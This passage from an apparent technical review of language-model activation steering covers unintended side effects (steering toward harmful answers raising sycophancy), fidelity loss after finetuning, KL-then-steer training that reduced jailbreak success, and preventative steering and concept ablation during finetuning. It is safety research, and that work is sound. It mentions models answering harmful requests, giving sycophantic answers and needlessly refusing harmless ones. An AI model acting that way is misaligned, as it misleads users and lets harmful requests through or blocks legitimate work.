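Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts needed to impersonate Marie Curie. Their results fit this explanation, but they steered at only one layer, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

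Across the 50 behaviours, the length of the average difference had almost no correlation with the behaviour score (−0.045). Developers therefore can't use length to choose a vector and still need to test on generated text. For the vegan advocate, more training examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, so collecting more pairs may be a better use of time than comparing lengths.

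### Changes in behaviours that nobody targeted

A fluent model that scores well on benchmarks can still have changed in other ways. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They aimed to increase harmful answers, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their entanglement score is the root mean square change over the n datasets outside the target category:

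entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²)

If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, the entanglement is 10, while the average absolute change is 5. Squaring the changes gives more weight to large ones and prevents gains from cancelling losses. But it counts improvements as side effects, so a developer also has to check the individual scores.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. The highest entanglement for any category was above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other models. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in every case.

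Some of the effects would be hard to guess:

- Steering a model to answer harmful requests made it more sycophantic.
- Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.
- With a gate in place, steering Llama against contradicting its source text also made it answer more harmful requests and agree with more toxic statements.

Siu and colleagues found a small effect on reasoning, whereas in Luo and colleagues' results CAA reduced the ARC-Challenge score from 66.3% to 25.0%. This may be because Siu and colleagues normally rejected any direction that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, while Luo and colleagues chose steering strengths only for their effect on behaviour.

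Without this check on ordinary instructions, entanglement more than doubled in many cases. A gate also reduced entanglement, usually without weakening the intended effect. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold.

Even with the check, social behaviours changed much more than reasoning did, so a limit on losses in MMLU or GSM8K needs to be paired with tests of other behaviours. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) gives the example of steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests. Testing the model only on those requests doesn't show whether it will still refuse harmful ones.

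Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for them by comparing the original and modified models' outputs on matched prompts, then applies statistical tests that control the share of false discoveries. Without this control, 100 tests at the 5% level would produce about five apparent side effects even if nothing had changed.

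### Vectors that lose precision after finetuning

A steering vector that works on a pretrained model may have a different effect after finetuning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning) tested steering against social stereotypes in both pretrained and finetuned models. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in pretrained models, but in finetuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

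An aggregate bias score can improve even when a model produces as many stereotypes as before. Suppose a model produces 40 stereotyped, 40 counter-stereotyped and 20 unrelated outputs, and steering changes these counts to 40, 55 and 5. The share of stereotypes among the relevant outputs falls from 50% to 42%. Separate counts would make it clear that steering had mostly replaced unrelated outputs with counter-stereotyped ones.

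Raedler and colleagues suggest that finetuning concentrates activations in fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours. Even if this is wrong, most models in use have been finetuned, so a developer has to test the vector on the exact version that will run.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

The repairs so far change the intervention. Another option is to change the model so that the same intervention does less harm. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced an early version called KL-then-steer. It trains the model to give its normal outputs on harmless prompts even while a steering vector is active. The loss is

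L = E[KL(p_steered ‖ p_original)]

where E is the average over harmless prompts and steering vectors. The original, unsteered model supplies p_original. In this order, the divergence is especially large when the steered model favours a token that the original considers very unlikely.

The method has four steps:

1. Build many vectors from sentences about concepts such as crime or anger, contrasted with harmless ones such as tennis.
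2. For each training batch, choose a vector at random and scale it by a random multiplier between −c and c. In some batches, use no steering, to help preserve the model's normal performance.
3. Train the model with LoRA to lower the loss.
4. At run time, steer the trained model with a vector for refusing harmful requests.

Stickland and colleagues found that this training didn't cancel the effect of steering altogether, because the training prompts were ordinary questions and jailbreaks look quite different. The new weights thus act somewhat like a gate, with the same risk of missed cases and false alarms.

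On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best version allowed 44% fewer successful jailbreaks than the original model. Manual jailbreaks had succeeded about 20% of the time, so roughly 11% would still succeed. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 rates for quality, fell by only 1.5%. Without the extra training, strong steering could lower that score by a full point out of ten.

The trained model also responded better to steering against sycophancy on TruthfulQA. At a given steering strength, it chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct one more often. One training run can therefore work for several vectors. But 80 conversations are too few to detect a small loss in any one skill.

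### Steering during finetuning

Finetuning can teach a model an unwanted trait along with the intended skill. For example, a model trained on answers that always agree with the user may become sycophantic. A developer could subtract a sycophancy vector whenever the model runs, but this brings back the drawbacks of steering.

Preventative steering, a 2025 method, instead applies a persona vector during finetuning. A persona vector is a contrastive steering vector for a character trait, and a developer needs only a description of the trait to make one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector applied, the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

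The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during training to keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose, as a simplification, that the sycophantic training answers require a value of 4 along the vector and the model starts at 1. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce 4. If the developer adds 3 during training, the value is already 4, so training doesn't push the weights to change it. After training, the developer removes the vector and the model returns to 1.

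Steering strength matters here too. Adding 2 leaves a gap of 1, so the weights learn part of the trait and the final value is 2. Adding 5 makes the activation too sycophantic for the data, so the weights compensate and the final value is −1. A developer should therefore measure both the trait and its opposite after training, with steering turned off.

A model trained with preventative steering runs without a vector, so no vector pushes its activations out of their normal range at run time. This is a good reason to expect less damage than from steering during use, but finetuning can itself lower general capability. To compare the two methods fairly, a developer can finetune two models on the same data, one with preventative steering and one without, and steer only the second at run time. Both models should show the trait equally weakly before the developer compares their MMLU scores.

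### Finetuning with a concept removed

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, another method from 2025, also intervenes only during training, but it removes the unwanted concept instead of adding it. Each training pass uses zero ablation along the concept's directions, the rows of R. Later layers can't read the concept from these directions, so the model has to fit the training data in some other way. The training signal changes too. If g lists how quickly the loss changes with each number in the ablated activation, the corresponding signal for the original activation is

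g − RᵀRg

During training, later layers receive an activation with no component along the ablated directions. For h = (3, 4, 1) and R = (1, 0, 0), they receive (0, 4, 1), so small changes to the first coordinate of h cannot affect the loss. After training, the developer stops ablating and the model runs normally.

Preventative steering and concept ablation both reduce the pressure on a model to learn an unwanted trait during training. Preventative steering adds the trait to the activations, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Concept ablation stops the model from using the trait to fit the data, but it can fail if the model also represents the concept along other directions. It can also remove information required for the intended skill. For example, ablating a direction for deception might make it harder for the model to learn to detect fraud if fraud detection relies on the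 same direction.

### The costs of repair by training

A developer can switch off a steering vector immediately, or use a different one for each request. A change to the weights affects every request, and undoing it means loading an earlier version of the model. KL-then-steer keeps some of the flexibility of steering because its vectors remain adjustable. With preventative steering or concept ablation, changing the strength or the concept requires another finetuning run.

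Training also takes longer than changing a vector, and it can itself reduce general capability. In Luo and colleagues' tests, LoRA finetuning for the target behaviours lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 29.0%, compared with 66.6% under SKOP. This was ordinary finetuning, with no measure to protect general capability.

For an urgent problem, such as a new jailbreak, a gated vector is more practical than training, and a developer can use SKOP if the vector acts on queries. Training makes more sense when the same intervention would otherwise run for months, or when the developer already plans to finetune. After training, the activations may no longer match those used to build the existing vectors and gates, so the developer has to recalibrate both and repeat the tests on the new weights.
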